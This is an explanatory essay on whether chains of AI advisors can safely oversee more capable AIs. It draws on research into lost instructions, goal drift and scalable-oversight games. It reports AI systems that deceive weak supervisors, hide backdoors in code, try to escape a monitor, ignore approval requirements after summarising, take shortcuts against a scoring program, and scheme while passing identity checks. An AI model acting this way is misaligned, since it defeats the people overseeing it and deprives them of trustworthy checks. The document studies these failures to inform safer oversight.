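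Withdrawing trust is also harder when people have come to depend on a system. The Dutch government stopped trusting DigiNotar on 3 September 2011, but its own DigiNotar certificates remained valid until 28 September, and in November the tax administration was still using some other DigiNotar certificates, with extra precautions. A city that discovers a fault in the middle advisor would be in a worse position. When an authority revokes an intermediate certificate, everything below it becomes invalid, but customers can get replacements elsewhere. Under succession, the city could cancel the credentials of the upper advisor and the water AI, but it would then have nobody to run the plant unless it had kept an older system or trained staff in reserve. It should arrange a replacement before it needs one. Approvals that expire unless renewed would also help by limiting how long an undiscovered fault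 can last.

### What a signature can't show

Software can check a signature exactly, and a valid one shows which key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the message is true, and DigiNotar's false certificates had valid signatures. If the upper advisor signs its recommendation of chloramine, the engineer can be confident about where it came from, but the signature doesn't show whether the advisor understands old pipes or shares her goals.

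A certificate authority also has a much easier check to make than an AI mentor does. To find out whether an applicant controls a website, it can ask them to put a random code on the site and then look for it. No such test exists for good judgement or honest aims. Limits on certificates are also easy to enforce, because software can compare two addresses letter by letter. A rule that the middle advisor may approve work on corrosion but not on disinfectants would be much vaguer. The chloramine question involves both subjects, so a person or AI would have to decide which part of the rule applied.

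Identity is also less informative for an AI. Developers can sign a fingerprint of a model's weights, which would prove that the city is running the model they tested. But a scheming model would have the same weights during the tests as afterwards, so its certificate would be correct without revealing the scheming.

Delegated credentials are more useful here because they limit the damage even when the advice is bad. If the engineer gives the water AI a token that covers one street for one month, and the control system enforces those limits, a mistake about lead can affect only the people who live on that street. A capable advisor could still persuade her to grant a wider permission.

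## What is lost at each link?

Even if every advisor in a chain is honest, correctly identified and properly authorised, the water AI can still do something the engineer never wanted, because some of her meaning may be lost each time one party passes it to the next. Fidelity is how much of the humans' intent remains at the end of the chain. Three kinds of loss reduce it, and all three could affect the chloramine decision.

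The question loses detail as it passes down the chain. The water AI asks whether it may switch to chloramine, given that three districts have lead pipes and the records for a fourth are missing. Each advisor shortens the question for a weaker one, until the engineer reads only, "Is chloramine an acceptable disinfectant for this plant?" She would say yes, although she would have said no to the original question.

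The answer changes meaning on its way up. Suppose she replies, "Yes, once somebody has checked the pipes." The lower advisor reports that she approves, subject to a pipe check. The middle advisor reports that she approves and recommends a pipe check, which turns her condition into a suggestion before her answer reaches the water AI.

The aims can also drift, usually over many decisions. The engineer wants people to stay healthy, but the lower advisor mostly sees her react to test results, so it passes on a concern for good test results. The water AI might then work hard to perfect the water leaving the plant and miss the lead that the water later picks up from old plumbing.

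### When a yes becomes a no

Suppose the engineer sends a plain yes or no, and each link has a 5% chance of reversing it. The chance that the message is right after n links is

(1 + 0.9^n)/2

The 0.9 is the gap between a link's 95% chance of passing the message on correctly and its 5% chance of reversing it. Each further link multiplies the gap by 0.9, so it shrinks from 90 percentage points to 81, then 73. After ten links it is 35 points, so the message is right 67% of the time and wrong 33%.

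| Links | Chance the message is right | Information left, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 86% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.27 |
| 10 | 67% | 0.09 |
| 20 | 56% | 0.01 |

The chance that no link makes a mistake falls faster, to 60% after ten links, than the chance that the final message is correct, because two reversals cancel out. The last column assumes that yes and no were equally likely originally, so a perfect message would carry one bit. After ten links the message is still right more often than a coin toss, but it has lost about 91% of its information. The discounting rule described earlier lowers how much the engineer should believe a message, whereas here the message itself changes.

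The data processing inequality is a theorem that applies to messages of any kind. If the middle advisor learns what the engineer said only from the lower advisor's report, it can't learn more about her words than the report contains, however it analyzes the report. *KVMem* (2026), a paper on AI agents' memory, explains that if two different histories produce the same summary, nobody can tell from the summary which one happened. If the lower advisor writes "approved, pipe check noted" for both a strict condition and a passing remark, even a superintelligent reader couldn't tell from the report which she meant.

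A later link can recover lost information only if it has another way to get it. It could ask the engineer, read her original message, or use knowledge of lead to guess that she would have insisted on a pipe check. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a similar theoretical result that chains of AI agents degrade unless new evidence enters.

The inequality limits how much information is available, but not how well anyone uses it. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies it to messages between AIs and notes that several agents may still outperform a single agent that uses a long text poorly. Similarly, a good summary can help an engineer who would get lost in the 400-page original, even though the summary contains less information.

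### Layers of management

Economists studied this problem in companies long before AI advisors existed. *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) models a firm as a pyramid in which each manager directs the same number of people and each layer carries out a fixed share of what the layer above intends. Suppose each manager directs five people and that share is 90%. A firm with four levels has 125 workers at the bottom, who do as much useful work as 91 would if they did exactly what the top manager wanted. A firm with seven levels has 15,625 workers at the bottom, who do the useful work of about 8,300.

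Each new level adds output, but output per worker keeps falling while the firm pays everybody in full. Eventually another level costs more than it brings in, which limits the firm's size. A chain of mentors adds levels for a different reason, to make each step in capability smaller. As with misalignment, though, smaller steps help only if each one also loses less of the engineer's intent. Eight links would each have to preserve about 95% of that intent to match four that each preserve 90%.

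Two economists, Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz, later questioned the fixed share. In 1978 they showed that the effect of the losses depends on how managers supervise. The losses build up and limit the firm's size if employees know when somebody is checking them, but need not limit it if employees can't tell. That is a good argument for unannounced checks in a chain of AIs.

Williamson later attributed the limits on firm size to four related factors, which Canbäck (2004) set out to test in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*. Distorted communication is only one of them. The others include the insularity of bureaucrats and the effects of specialisation on the atmosphere at work, which seem less relevant to AIs.

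In a model Luis Garicano published in 2000, workers handle routine problems and pass the hard ones to people who know more. In a chain of mentors that uses referral, the water AI instead sends its hardest questions to weaker and weaker judges. A weaker advisor may be unable to use the full question, so carelessness is not the only possible reason for simplifying it.

### People who each see one part

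Christiano's amplification depends on splitting hard questions into parts. The research organisation Ought tested this kind of splitting on people and was developing two web apps for this (Ought, 2018). People used Mosaic to break a question into smaller questions, and Relay to divide up a problem however they liked.

A later trial by Ought (2020) used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, then built an argument for the claim out of smaller claims and short quotes. A second expert chose quotes to undermine the argument. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and never saw the review. A claim passed only if every step of its argument passed.

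Without any evidence, judges did no better than chance. With the fullest arguments, the best method of combining their judgements passed 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. But Ought chose this method after seeing the data, and other methods did much worse. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotes, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit. The reviewer meant immature adults, but the clues were scattered across the review and no short quote could convey them. Nine false claims passed under a more lenient way of combining judgements, and in eight of those cases judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. An engineer at the end of a chain could make the same mistake. She can tell whether the evidence in front of her supports a claim, but may not notice that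 nobody has mentioned a pipe survey.

Some work does split well. A participant in a similar experiment, *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, recalled that ten minutes was enough to write a fast test for prime numbers, because the task didn't require understanding the whole problem. Deciding whether a city's pipes can tolerate a new disinfectant is much harder to split this way.

### How AIs retell a text

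Language models have made these experiments much cheaper. In the children's game of telephone, players whisper a message from one to the next. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) ran a version of this game with six models and 20 texts. In each chain, copies of one model rephrased a text, took inspiration from it or continued it, 50 times in a row.

The texts' length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity tended towards fixed points, which Perez and colleagues call attractors, so the changes were not just noise. To find an attractor, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of a chain from its value at the start. If the line has slope s and intercept I, repeating the process leads to I/(1 − s). This is the equation used earlier for misalignment growing across generations, applied to a property such as length. Looser instructions gave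 stronger attractors.

Testing a single link can be misleading. In one comparison, Mistral-7B's text was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine.

*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) found fixed points in the wording too. When models always chose the most likely next word, repeated rephrasing soon settled into one sentence or a short cycle of sentences. One model kept alternating between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Adding some randomness to the choice of words produced more variety, though sentences could still recur.

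A chain of models can badly distort facts. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), small models translated English texts into other languages and back 100 times. One news story began with a lorry driver fined because his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. After 100 trips through Thai, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it. Chains through French preserved much more. In chains with four other languages and two models, only about 5% of what the text stated still agreed with the original after ten rounds. Strict instructions helped, as did removing nearly all randomness from the models' word choices.

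In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) test something closer to what advisors do. They passed a news article about library renovations through 100 steps, telling each AI to share the important parts with the next, and tracked 26 details. About nine survived on average, with most of the loss in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but hedged statements had a half-life of one step. When the last AI rewrote the message for a human reader, it recovered essentially none of the lost details, as the data processing inequality would suggest.

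They also passed on ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. An engineer at the end of such a chain would read almost equally confident advice whether the original said "might loosen some lead" or "will certainly loosen lead". She might not suspect that the advice had changed, because readers found the final texts more credible and polished than the originals, although they remembered fewer facts from them.

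Nobody is proposing a chain of 100 mentors, and telling AIs to share the important parts invites them to leave things out. But hedges disappeared quickly enough to matter in a chain of four links. Retellings that converge on a fixed point are also worse than noisy ones, because they tend to agree on the same wrong version and so lack the differences that can alert a reader.

### Conditions that become suggestions

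An experiment in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) closely parallels what happened to the engineer's pipe check. An AI reviewer correctly identified that an action, such as sending a document to a supplier, still needed somebody's approval. A second AI wrote a handoff note, and a third acted on it. When the note stated the requirement directly, the third AI never took the forbidden action.

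Simulated chains of summaries weakened or dropped the requirement in 97.2% of cases, and the last AI took the forbidden action in 31.9%. Notes that left the missing approval for someone to resolve later preserved the wording better but led to forbidden actions in 60.8% of cases, so mentioning a condition is not enough to keep it in force. Sun and colleagues had AIs write notes in these styles on purpose, for invented office tasks, so the figures don't measure how often such notes occur in real work.

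When a long task fills an AI agent's working memory, the agent usually writes a summary and continues from that. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the next summary kept each of 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The summaries left out 6.2% of instructions about what to build, but about 36% of those on how to work and 37% of those on what not to do or touch.

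An agent can often tell from its files what it is building, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. Similarly, anyone can see from the plant's equipment that the city is moving to chloramine, but not that the engineer ruled out the old districts. The loss also grows with repeated summaries. In another test by Salle and colleagues, with three rules against cheating, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth left out almost two.

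Summaries can also add things that weren't in the original. *Slipstream* (2026) describes a summary that turned a correction to one part of a program into an instruction to change the whole program. An agent that reads only the summary can't tell established facts from the writer's guesses. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traces 29 of the 35 failed runs it analysed to an agent carrying out something in a summary.

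### Inheriting a predecessor's drift

An AI that keeps to its goal when working alone may abandon it after taking over from a weaker AI. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise profit for an imaginary investment fund, then put them under pressure, through news and messages, to cut emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted from the goal, while the newer models kept to it almost perfectly for 30 rounds.

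The newer models then took over from GPT-4o-mini, which had drifted over 30 rounds. Several kept drifting in the same direction. Others seemed to identify the right goal but failed to return to it, and only GPT-5.1 resisted the drift consistently across the trading experiments. Menon and colleagues also tested a simulated emergency room and found that the size of the effect depended heavily on the setting.

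The newest of these models are about a year old, and their drift came from the record they were given, not from training. Still, a chain of mentors involves a stronger AI continuing a weaker one's work. The upper advisor could pick up a preference for good test results just by reading how the middle advisor handled the last thousand decisions.

### Repairs and their costs

Repeating messages is the simplest repair. If each link sends a yes or no three times, with independent errors, and the receiver takes the majority, the error per link falls from 5% to about 0.7%. After ten links, the answer is right 93% of the time instead of 67%. Running three separate ten-link chains and taking the majority only at the end gives 75%, because the errors have built up by then. Repetition takes three times as many messages, and it fails if the copies make the same mistakes. For example, three copies of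 a model that tones down warnings would probably all tone down the same warning.

The engineer could also question the upper advisor directly. At 5% error per link, its yes or no would reach her correctly 95% of the time, compared with 86% through the two advisors between them. But she would lose their help in judging whether the advice was good. It seems safer to keep the chain and use direct questions to test it. She could pick a few decisions at random, ask the upper advisor what it thought she had said, and compare that with what she actually said. She doesn't need to know chemistry to do this, though it takes her time and catches only some mistakes.

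Returning to the original is the best-supported way to repair the loss. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) compared two ways of playing 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, a single AI played each game eight times and remembered everything. In the other, a chain of eight AIs played once each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. For most of the six models tested, the eighth AI in the chain did about as well as the single AI on its fourth try.

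A new AI that received the complete record showed no clear loss, so changing players was not the problem. Liu then let each note's writer read the record of every earlier game, but kept the 300-character limit. In the games where notes had caused the largest losses, this recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models. Asking for better notes without giving the writer the record barely helped. A rule that takes several games to work out is easy to lose, because no single player sees enough to know which observations matter.

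The same change recovered only 40% of the loss for a weaker model, which was worse at summarising a full record. In a chain of mentors, the weakest advisor writes the final summary for the engineer, so the engineer may benefit least from the change. Somebody also has to store the record, and every advisor has to spend time reading it.

Restoring the engineer's exact conditions takes less effort. When Sun and colleagues put the full requirement back into damaged notes, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Telling the last AI to check for authorisation reduced the rate almost as much, to 1.6%, but left the notes damaged for anybody who used them later.

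Reminders don't always work. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a test in which an agent was told not to delete emails without approval. After summarising its work, the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 runs, and in 13 of 100 when it also got a reminder. Drifting aims are even harder to correct with reminders. In the investment simulation, several models followed the weaker model's example even though the original goal remained in their instructions throughout.

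## How often does a chain of overseers hold when measured?

Even if every message in a chain of mentors arrives intact, a more capable AI may outwit the one checking it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in single contests. From those results, they estimated that a chain would hold between 9% and 52% of the time against an AI well above the first overseer's level, depending on the task. They did not run the chain. Other researchers have run chains, but mostly to train models on tasks such as chess puzzles and mathematics, where the stronger model had no reason to resist.

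### Four games

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. Fourteen language models played both roles in four games, except that one model did not play Debate and another refused to play Wargames.

Mafia is a party game with one secret Mafia member and five villagers, who act as the overseers. Each night the Mafia member removes a villager, and each day the survivors talk and vote somebody out. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia member in time. In Debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the overseer judges which is right. In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a fault in a working program, and the overseer has to tell whether the program is faulty. Wargames is a story about a company close to building human-level AI. The opponent plays the company's AI, which is trying to escape,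 and the overseer plays its monitor. A third model narrates and decides after five rounds whether the AI got out.

Engels and colleagues turned the win rates into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Each model has two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. If the overseer's rating is R and the opponent's is S, then

overseer's chance of winning = 1/(1 + 10^((S − R)/400))

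Two sides with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. An overseer with a 400-point lead wins 91% of the time, and one with an 800-point lead wins 99%.

For general ability they used another Elo rating, from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They expected skill at any game to follow general ability in three stages. At first, a model is too weak to understand the game, and a small gain in general ability doesn't improve its play. Above some threshold, skill rises in a straight line with general ability. It levels off when there is nothing left to learn, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses. A simple counting game with a known winning strategy showed roughly this pattern.

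The slopes of those lines varied a lot across the four oversight games. In Mafia, both sides improved with general ability, but the villagers improved faster. In Debate and Wargames, the overseers improved and the opponents hardly did. Backdoor Code is more worrying because, although overseers were ahead among the models tested, opponents gained more from extra ability, so the lines eventually cross. That projection may be too pessimistic. The more capable opponents were not better at hiding a fault. They more often produced a faulty program that met the rules of the game, and their line could flatten once nearly every attempt does.

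### From one contest to a chain

In the calculation, the first overseer faces a slightly more capable opponent. If the overseer wins, that opponent becomes the trusted overseer in the next contest, against a still more capable one. The chain holds only if the overseer wins every contest, so its chance of holding is the product of the chances of winning each one. This calculation quantifies the second premise of the bootstrapping argument, that each AI can judge a slightly more capable one.

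The table gives the results when the final opponent's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's, using the best number of steps for each game. With a gap that size, people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times in eleven.

| Game | Overseer's skill as models improve | Opponent's skill as models improve | Chance the chain holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Stays flat | 51.7% |
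| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slowly | Rises faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Stays nearly flat | 9.4% |

Oversight looks most successful in Debate by far, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. In Wargames, overseers gained more from extra ability than their opponents did, so the low success rate implies that the opponents started well ahead. Success rates fall as the gap in ability between overseer and opponent widens. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite the American safety goal for nuclear reactors, which is less than one chance in 10,000 per year of core damage.

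### How many steps to take

For the simple case in which both sides gain one point of skill at the game for every point of general ability, the chance that the chain holds is

(1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))^(−n)

The general gap, G, is how far the final opponent's general rating exceeds the first overseer's. The domain gap, D, is the same difference in their ratings at the game. The chain has n equal steps. D − G is the opponent's lead at the game when both sides have the same general ability, and is negative if the overseer leads. G/n is what the opponent gains from being one step more capable than its overseer.

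Suppose the general gap is 800 points. If the domain gap is 0, the final opponent is as good at the game as the first overseer, and any overseer leads an opponent of equal general ability by 800 points. If the domain gap is 1,000 points, an opponent of equal general ability leads the overseer by 200 points.

| Steps | Domain gap 0: each step | Domain gap 0: whole chain | Domain gap 1,000: each step | Domain gap 1,000: whole chain |
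|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 91% | 83% | 3% | 0.09% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 88% | 11% | 0.002% |
| 10 | 98.4% | 85% | 17% | Almost zero |
| 20 | 98.8% | 78% | 20% | Almost zero |

With a domain gap of 0, splitting the climb helps a great deal at first, and five steps are best. With more than five, the chain holds less often, because an overseer loses about 1% of contests even against an opponent of its own general ability. Smaller steps can't reduce that 1%, and each added step is another chance to lose. A chain of 100 steps would hold only 35% of the time.

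With a domain gap of 1,000, even splitting the climb into two steps lowers the chance of success, and each further step lowers it more. The overseer has at most a 24% chance of winning any step, however small, and the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step.

Intermediate levels help only where the overseer has the advantage at equal ability, and a tiny advantage isn't enough. If the overseer leads by just 20 points at equal ability, one step across the 800-point gap succeeds 1.1% of the time and two steps succeed 1.0% of the time. When the two sides gain from ability at different rates, the numerical results suggest that whether intermediate levels help depends on the overseer's average lead over the whole climb. Where overseers are very far ahead, the best number of steps is about one for every 174 points of general ability, or four to five for an 800-point gap.

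Before the city adds a middle advisor, it could take two copies of the lower advisor and test whether one can get a harmful plan past the other. If the copy doing the checking usually fails to stop the plan, adding more advisors of the same kind would probably make the chain less safe.

Even when each chain is reliable, the chance that at least one fails grows with every use. If the city built a new chain for each upgrade of the water AI, and each had an 88% chance of holding, the chance that all of them had held would fall below half by the sixth upgrade. Engels and colleagues suggest describing this as a half-life of control, which depends on how often people take the risk and how large it is each time.

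### Why the percentages are rough

The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two were 400 points apart. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines beyond their data to get the figures for a 400-point gap. The most capable model tested was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, which is far behind current systems.

The experiments also covered only single contests. Multiplying their results assumes that the steps in a chain are independent, which is doubtful for advisors with shared training. The opponents were deceptive because they were instructed to be, and a model with lasting aims of its own might behave differently. Engels and colleagues say that training models to be adversarial would have been more realistic, but they couldn't do it across the range of models they used because many were proprietary.

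A bigger problem is that the calculation promotes each beaten opponent to trusted overseer. Villagers who vote out the Mafia member have caught an opponent, but they have not made it trustworthy. In a real chain, somebody would have to retrain or replace an AI that failed its check and then check again, which would raise the same problems of selection and hidden scheming that Armstrong's and Clymer's proposals run into.

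Some of the simplifications make the estimates too low. In Backdoor Code, for instance, the overseer sees only the program, whereas developers could also study the model that wrote it or limit what the program can do. For these reasons, the rule about equal ability deserves more weight than any of the percentages. Industry experience can't yet replace the percentages either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, from October 2026, reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

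### Training through intermediate models

Researchers have built chains in which a weaker model trains a stronger one. The weaker model answers a set of questions, with some mistakes, and the stronger model trains on those answers. The researchers hope the stronger model will learn the intended task without copying the mistakes.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues used weaker models from the GPT-4 family to teach stronger ones. A student scored 0% if it did no better than its teacher and 100% if it did as well as it would have after training on correct answers. Students nearly always beat their teachers, and on 22 language tasks the largest students often scored above 50%.

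Burns and colleagues then tested chains with three links, placing two models of intermediate size between the weakest and strongest. This helped substantially with chess puzzles, especially for the largest students. In preliminary experiments, it helped only slightly with the language tasks and not at all with training reward models.

Burns and colleagues think the difference makes sense. In chess, a weak teacher helped a slightly stronger student but was nearly useless to a much stronger one, so it helped to move up in small steps. In the other tasks, a larger gap in strength between teacher and student did not make results worse. The reward-modelling result is the most discouraging for a chain of mentors, because judging what people would prefer is close to a mentor's job. In that task, students typically recovered only about 10% of the performance gap, with or without intermediate models.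 Burns and colleagues concluded that simple bootstrapping would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

Two papers from the following year found modest benefits. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) measured how much a strong model deceived a weak supervisor. Adding an intermediate model consistently lowered the deception score, possibly because its knowledge covered some cases that the weak model's didn't, which gave the strong model fewer chances to deceive. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) trained GPT-4o mini on answers that had passed through GPT-3.5 Turbo. The extra step gave some protection against the weak teacher's errors, but too many still got through.

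All of this works less well when the test data differ from the training data. In that case, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, plain weak-to-strong training often left the strong model worse than its weak teachers. They got much better results by using several weak teachers and learning how much weight to give each. They tested single links, but the problem matters for chains because every successor takes on work that its predecessor never did.

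### Longer chains

The longest clearly documented chain has four links. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model, with 0.5 billion parameters (a rough measure of size), on mathematics. It then taught a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which taught one with 3 billion, and so on through 7 billion to 14 billion. At each link, the student wrote its own solutions and the teacher scored them piece by piece.

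Bao and colleagues ran eight chains with two training methods, and every chain did slightly worse than direct teaching. In one, the 14-billion-parameter model reached 76.8% at the end of the chain, compared with 77.7% when the smallest model taught it directly. Longer chains also ended slightly lower than shorter ones. The differences were about a point or two and came from single runs, so any one of them could be chance, but they all went in the same direction.

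One comparison from the chain particularly weakens the bootstrapping argument. After its training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.0%, against 39.8% for the model that had taught it, yet it was the worse teacher of the two for the 3-billion-parameter model. In a chain of mentors, the middle advisor could similarly outperform the lower one on every test of water chemistry and still be no better at training the upper advisor.

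Copying a weaker model's solutions lowered scores far more than adding links to the chain did. In a separate test, Bao and colleagues had the 14-billion-parameter model imitate solutions written by the smallest model before training it in the usual way. Its best score was 19.4 points lower than without the imitation. This suggests that a weak advisor should grade its successor's own work rather than supply answers to copy.

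Gains can also disappear when teacher and student are the same size. In *Bootstrapped On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a model that had improved to 23.15% accuracy on competition mathematics taught a copy of its original version, which reached only 19.44%. When the improved model learned from a copy of itself that could see the reference solutions, its accuracy fell to 3.33%.

The most successful chain filtered the teacher's answers at each link. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to read a teacher's internal activity and estimate whether its answer to a chess puzzle was right. The student then trained only on the answers rated most likely to be right. The first teacher solved 6.9% of the puzzles, but about 95% of the answers that the filter kept were correct. The student became the next teacher, and the process repeated up to a 14-billion-parameter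 model.

| Chain | Final score with one direct link | Final score through intermediate models |
|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues, mathematics | 77.7% | 76.8% |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, chess without the filter | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, chess with the filter | 44.1% | 48.2% |

With the filter, the chain beat training on the same number of official solutions, which gave 40.0%. So gains can build up along a chain if something keeps the errors out. But the filter had to learn from puzzles with known answers, which brought outside evidence into the chain. The filter worked on new sets of questions in the same format and got worse when the type of task changed. An engineer could supply past cases of corrosion with known outcomes, but for a question nobody has settled, she would have to hope that the filter still worked.

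AI may find better methods than people have found. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine Claude agents, which worked on a single link between two small models. The task was to predict which chat answers people prefer, similar to the task on which Burns and colleagues recovered so little of the gap. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

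The agents could submit unlimited attempts to a program that scored them against the correct answers. Nobody would have those answers for an AI whose work people can't judge. The agents also looked for shortcuts. On a mathematics task, for example, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they could do well without using the weak teacher. In Anthropic's production training, one of their best methods improved Claude Sonnet 4 by only half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they had not drawn out enough of what the larger model already knew.

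## Do advisors with shared training fail together?

Advisors with shared training often fail together, and so do many advisors from different developers. A second AI's approval therefore usually adds less safety than it seems to. Errors are correlated when two systems make mistakes on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Correlated errors are especially dangerous in a chain of mentors, because each advisor may have helped train the next and all of them probably learned from much of the same text.

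### What a second check is worth

Suppose the lower and middle advisors both check the water AI's plans, and each misses 10% of the faults. If their misses are independent, the middle advisor catches nine-tenths of what the lower one misses, and only 1% of faults get past both. If their misses are correlated, the share that gets past both is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is each advisor's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both advisors miss exactly the same faults. With p at 10% and r at 0.6, both advisors miss 1% + 5.4% = 6.4% of faults. The middle advisor catches only 36% of what the lower one misses, although its own miss rate is still 10%.

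For a larger group, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula from survey statistics. A group of k advisors with an average correlation of r counts as

k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. Ten advisors correlated at 0.6 count as about 1.6, and no number of them could count as more than 1/r, or about 1.7. The formula measures how far the advisors' errors would cancel out in an average. It doesn't give the chance that all of them miss a fault, which depends on how their errors overlap.

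Advisors with shared training might fail together because they share a blind spot. Suppose all advisors miss the same 6.25% of faults, and each independently misses 4% of the rest. Each advisor then misses 10% overall, and the misses of any two advisors have a correlation of 0.6.

| Number of advisors | Faults that get past all of them if misses are independent | Faults that get past all of them with the blind spot |
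|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6.26% |
| 10 | One in ten billion | 6.25% |

With the shared blind spot, a third advisor is almost useless. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) assumes a milder problem, in which errors come partly from a hidden factor that all the AIs share and partly from noise specific to each one. If the shared factor is how hard a fault is to see, adding advisors keeps helping, but slowly.

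### A blind spot in a chain

A blind spot can have an ordinary cause. Perhaps the advisors were trained on reports that nearly all gave lead levels for water leaving the plant, so every advisor learned that normal levels there mean the tap water is safe.

An engineer who asks ten advisors side by side can see when they disagree. Under succession, each AI examines only the next one. If the lower advisor doesn't know that lead can enter the water after it leaves the plant, it won't test the middle advisor on that, and it will approve a middle advisor with the same gap. The middle advisor will then approve an upper advisor with the gap, and so on. The engineer gets a good report however long the chain is, even though no advisor is lying.

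Correlation can also make a chain less likely to break. If four links each work 90% of the time and one failure ruins the chain, the chain holds 66% of the time when failures are independent. With the failure pattern in the blind-spot example, it holds about 80% of the time, because the failures tend to happen together. The estimates in the previous section treated links as independent, so they may be too low. But when a chain with correlated failures breaks, the other advisors are unlikely to notice.

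### How alike AI mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of hundreds of models. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since any two good models will agree on most right answers. On 14,042 four-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while choosing at random among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a second set of questions, usually with ten choices, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

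Two of the models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A city that buys advisors from two companies might therefore not know whether the advisors are independent of each other.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often. Pairs of more accurate models also made more similar errors, even after allowing for company, size and design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar ability from other developers. This is a problem at the top of a chain, where people most need independent checks and are least able to provide them.

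Later researchers measured the correlation directly. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasts by versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini.

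| Task | Models | Correlation of errors | Independent models they count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Which of two answers is better | 3 leading models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Rough numerical estimates | 30 answers from different small models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Forecasts | 3 models | 0.77 | 1.2 |

In Kohli's test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right only 91% of the time. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings that the models share.

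Hossain and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss. Their three leading models were each right 91–93% of the time, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. The correlation of 0.6 in the example above is therefore realistic for good models, though the correlation varies a lot with the task.

### Judges that prefer their own mistakes

Earlier research found that language models favour their own answers when they act as judges. Goel and colleagues tested whether using a different model as the judge is enough to prevent this. They had nine models mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions. The judges did not see the correct answers.

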